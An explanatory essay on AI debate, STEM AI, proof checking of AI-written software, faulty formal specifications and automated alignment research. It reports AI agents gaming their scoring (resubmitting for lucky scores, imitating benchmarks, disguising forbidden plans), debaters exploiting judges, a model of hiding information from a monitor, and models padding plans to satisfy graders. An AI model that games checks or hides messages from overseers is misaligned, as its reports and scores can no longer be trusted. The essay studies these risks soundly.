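Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed debates about detective stories with known culprits to 369 people. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or logical fallacies. The manipulation shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether or not that side was right. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the study used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge.

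### Would self-play lead to honest debaters?

Self-play would reliably produce honest debaters only if honesty were the best way to win over the judge. The judge determines which play is optimal, as the rules do in Go. With an imperfect judge, debaters may get better only at persuading that judge.

Suppose a critic convinces the judge 80% of the time when the solver's answer is wrong and 30% of the time when it is right. The solver then wins 70% of debates with right answers and 20% with wrong ones, so training favours right answers. If the critic learns tricks that also defeat 80% of right answers, the solver wins 20% of the time either way, and training no longer does. The incentive to answer correctly depends on the difference between the critic's two success rates, as it did for an imperfect verifier in repeated sampling, but here training can change both rates.

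Evidence is mixed on whether training pushes debaters to help the judge or exploit it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that self-play raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, but training to win overrode the instruction, with or without a critic. They still expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise warns that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge mathematics without special training.

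Even with a good judge, training might cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues worried that both agents could become honest, forget how to expose lies because neither told any, and then lose to an agent that started lying again. The losing player in the ladder game similarly had nothing left to learn from. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by pairing solvers and critics from different stages of training, and found no clear sign of them.

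A debater that answers honestly can still choose among several winning arguments for a hidden purpose (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*). In the paper's mathematical model, a debater shifts its probability estimates by amounts too small to make it lose, and uses the pattern of shifts to pass on information unrelated to the question. Each round carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes that the opponent check for small errors that persist over many rounds.

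## What does this imply for AI built for well-specified technical domains?

For mathematics and verified software, a general model that uses an exact checker now seems a better choice than a system that knows only technical subjects. The checker also provides some of the safety that people once hoped to get by limiting what an AI knows. But it can only check work against a written specification, and people specify the wrong thing surprisingly often.

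### The STEM AI proposal

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems and examine its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The model might become very good at protein folding while learning almost nothing about people.

The main purpose of keeping such a system ignorant of people is to make it worse at fooling us. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People test it on some made-up cities, and the designs look good. If the AI knows nothing about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good, because it had no way to aim for approval. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found designs that only look good.

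Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programmer might get the sign of the objective wrong. A system built to solve puzzles would then probably do less damage than one built to satisfy human preferences. They admit that a system's ignorance of people isn't complete protection, because people who keep rejecting designs they dislike and adjusting the system may end up selecting a version that fools them. But this selection happens only once per version, so the pressure should be weaker.

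STEM AI can succeed only if purely technical training is enough for useful work. Hubinger thought it might be, since better nanotechnology or cures for major diseases would be enormously valuable. But many technical tasks involve people. A transit system has to suit its passengers, for example, and it is unclear how to specify such a task exactly without modelling them. A STEM AI also couldn't help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because its safety depends on not modelling people. Hubinger worried that its discoveries could make dangerous AI easier to build without making it easier to control. Critics add that STEM AI wouldn't stop another developer from building an unrestricted system a year later.

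Developers would also have to keep human knowledge out, which is hard. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who wrote them, and engineering problems reveal what people need. AlphaZero comes close to excluding human knowledge because it learned from the rules of board games, but AlphaProof started with a huge amount of human-written code and mathematics.

Finally, technical skill would have to be safe in itself. Hubinger expected that the most capable STEM AIs might still pursue goals that conflict with ours, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A STEM AI could also build a second AI that thinks about people. Its answers could be dangerous even if it had no goals. The flaws in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are mathematical, and an attacker could exploit them without any knowledge of psychology.

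Today's leading models learned from much of the internet, so they know a great deal about people. A developer who wanted a true STEM AI, as originally proposed, would have to give up the training that made these models so capable. One alternative is to restrict an AI's agency rather than its subject matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own and almost no freedom to act. It would only estimate probabilities, and its training would aim to prevent it from developing goals.

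Another option is to keep the general model but switch to a proof checker, such as Lean's kernel, to judge its output. The kernel has no preferences for a model to exploit, so it provides the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, however much the model knows about people. But it checks only the formal result, and a model that can also run code or send messages can do harm that a proof checker can't detect.

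### Specialised and general systems

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised provers such as AlphaProof, and they often use a proof checker only at the end. Software verification seems to be going the same way. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) compared several systems at proving programs correct in Lean. General agents based on Claude Code did best, with Harmonic's specialised prover Aristotle close behind. Specialised models that write a whole proof in one go did much worse.

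The main experiments used CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks with formal specifications. GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved that it met the specification on 105 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 104, and the open model Kimi K2.5 on 77. All three could search Lean's library, run Lean and revise their work.

In another cited result, however, the specialised system Goedel-Code-Prover completed 54% of CLEVER's correctness proofs for programs written by GPT-5.2, while frontier reasoning models completed at most 23.6%. The general agents' 65% isn't directly comparable, because they wrote their own programs and could choose ones that were easy to prove correct. Together, the two results suggest that good tools account for much of the general models' recent advantage.

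David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, is pursuing a different kind of general system. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a learner that discovers knowledge from its own experience instead of from human data. Silver and Richard Sutton argued for this approach in a 2025 essay on what they called the "era of experience". In April 2026, the British government's Sovereign AI (2026) announced an investment in the company and offered it access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers.

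AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for the bet, but its opponent kept supplying it with new problems, and language models have so far struggled to create new problems for themselves. The investment announcement also lists AlphaProof among Silver's successes, although AlphaProof relied on human data to learn. The announcement reports no results from the new company.

If the bet succeeds, something like STEM AI could become possible again. A system that learned physics only from simulations would know very little about people. But someone would still have to build the simulations, and a system that learned from experience in the real world would soon encounter people anyway.

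### Who writes the specification?

A proof shows that a program satisfies its formal specification, but the specification may not match what anyone wanted. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a "provably correct" function called *inc* that should add one to a number but subtracts one instead. The function still satisfies its declared type, which requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

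The compression program lean-zip is a more serious example. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes how Claude rewrote the widely used zlib library in Lean with very little human guidance. Claude had no special training in theorem proving. It then proved that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level,

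decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is a strong guarantee that users will get their data back, but it covers only data that the program compressed itself, not malicious files made by someone else.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with such files. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is impressive for software of this kind. It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered:

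1. **A false file size.** A 156-byte archive can claim to contain several exabytes of compressed data. The program believed the claim, asked for more memory than the computer had and crashed. Nobody had proved anything about the part that reads archives.
2. **An overflow in Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, Lean's supporting C++ code asks for 24 + n bytes of memory. Computers store such numbers in 64 bits, so they wrap around to zero at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the total wraps around to 23, and the program may then write far more data than fits in 23 bytes.

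The runtime bug affected every version of Lean at the time. Even programs with perfect specifications were affected, because their proofs assume that the runtime works. The false file size is a more ordinary failure, in which nobody asked the right question.

### When half the specifications are wrong

Sosso and colleagues found arguably faulty specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks in the CLEVER benchmark. People had written all of these specifications, and the benchmark's developers accepted every finding.

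The most common mistake in Lean's notation was writing "and" instead of "if … then", which affected 15 tasks. Suppose a square-root function should satisfy "if x is at least zero, then the result squared equals x". With "and", the specification becomes "x is at least zero, and the result squared equals x". No program can satisfy that when x is −4, because a program can't control its input. In another 21 tasks, the specification described the wrong problem.

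A program can be proved correct even when its specification is faulty. Claude did this on 34 of the 81 tasks with faulty specifications. It succeeded more often when the specification was too weak (13 of 17 tasks) than when it had other faults (21 of 64). Another 13 tasks had sound specifications but ambiguous descriptions, so a model could write a different, equally reasonable specification and get no credit.

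Such mistakes also occur in software that people rely on. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes a wrong constant in the formal specification of a cryptography library by the company Cryspen. One function should multiply a number by 3,329, divide by a power of two and round to the nearest whole number. For an input of 1 and a divisor of 16, the right answer is 208. Before dividing, the specification added 1,664 instead of 8, so it gave 312.

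The library's code was correct. A proof linking the code to the specification would have exposed the mismatch, but the build settings made the checker accept that part without checking it. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, so its wider accusations should be treated with caution, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, as a partial remedy. For example, a program could sort a list by trying each possible order until it finds the right one. AI could then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same answer. This helps when a simple program can express what people want, but not when people disagree about what a voting system or medical device should do.

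### Automated alignment researchers

A research task also needs a specification, usually a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents at Anthropic tried to improve such scores. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

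Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. A typical attempt went as follows:

1. The agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A separate monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.
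5. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to see.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 50%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which favours methods that improve all of them. Scores of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of only 30%. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

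The best methods scored between 26%, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

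The agents had an advantage over the researchers, who submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents could revise theirs repeatedly and kept the best of around 150 attempts. Some of that advantage comes from luck, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. The comparison shows that agents can test many ideas at low cost, but not that they have better ideas.

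The agents also tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and the monitor may have missed some.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 agents created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, training on their best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agents optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, so the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

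All of this depended on people having found the failures and built tests for them. Agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is new or very rare. If a failure appears only after days of work, each experiment takes too long for agents to try hundreds of ideas.

### Will checking limit what people can delegate?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI gets cheaper, the time people have to check its work will become the main limit on how much value the economy gets from it. Suppose an AI writes 100 reports a day and the only qualified person can check five. If the AI becomes ten times faster, that person can still check only five, so the checked share falls from 5% to 0.5%.

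They sort work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone is the most worrying. A company that uses unchecked work keeps all the savings, while other people bear part of the harm if something goes wrong. The supply of checkers may also shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the junior jobs in which they learn. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray cites a figure from the economists' paper: employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen by around 16%. That fits the argument but doesn't show that checkers are already scarce.

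The argument is weakest where exact checkers exist. In the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, computers checked every step, and experts had to judge only whether the formal statement was right. Lean moves work like this out of the runaway risk zone. People's work shifts to specifications, which are much shorter than proofs but, as CLEVER shows, still easy to get wrong.

AI could also help check specifications, though Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence if the systems share blind spots. In the CLEVER audit, Claude found faults in 81 tasks, including one with a faulty supporting definition, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them flagged 77 of the same tasks. These results are encouraging, and people later confirmed the faults, but agreement between models can't reveal a mistake that all of them missed.

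### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Most work has no exact checker, so the value of training on checkable tasks depends partly on whether the skill carries over to other work. There is reason to expect it will, because breaking a problem into parts and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in almost any field.

Experiments have found some transfer between closely related tasks. Absolute Zero's model got better at mathematics by practising on code. Wilf and colleagues trained a model on one collection of verified programming problems and tested it on 85 functions from another. It succeeded in 16.2% of attempts, compared with 11.0% after training without self-generated problems. Both collections use the same language and checker, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as writing a business plan.

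AlphaZero's skill stayed narrow, since each game needed a separately trained copy. Language models share much more between tasks, but they can also learn to work out what their grader rewards instead of how to do the task. Such a model may do well on every checked task and then behave quite differently when nobody can check. The work on automated alignment researchers doesn't settle whether good performance carries over to unchecked tasks, since Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research.

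Developers can avoid relying on transfer by creating checks, even imperfect ones, for the other tasks. Goel, Hazra and colleagues did this for research plans, which are slow and expensive to test, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, with a list of ten things a good plan should include. A second model practised writing plans, and an unchanged copy of it graded them against the lists. The grader's job was easier because only the grader could see the list.

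Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. Training on one scientific field also improved plans in others, according to a panel of AI judges. Early versions of the model learned to write longer and longer plans, which cover more items on the list, so the researchers had to impose a strict length limit. The experts judged the plans without running the experiments, so the study doesn't show whether the preferred plans would lead to better research.
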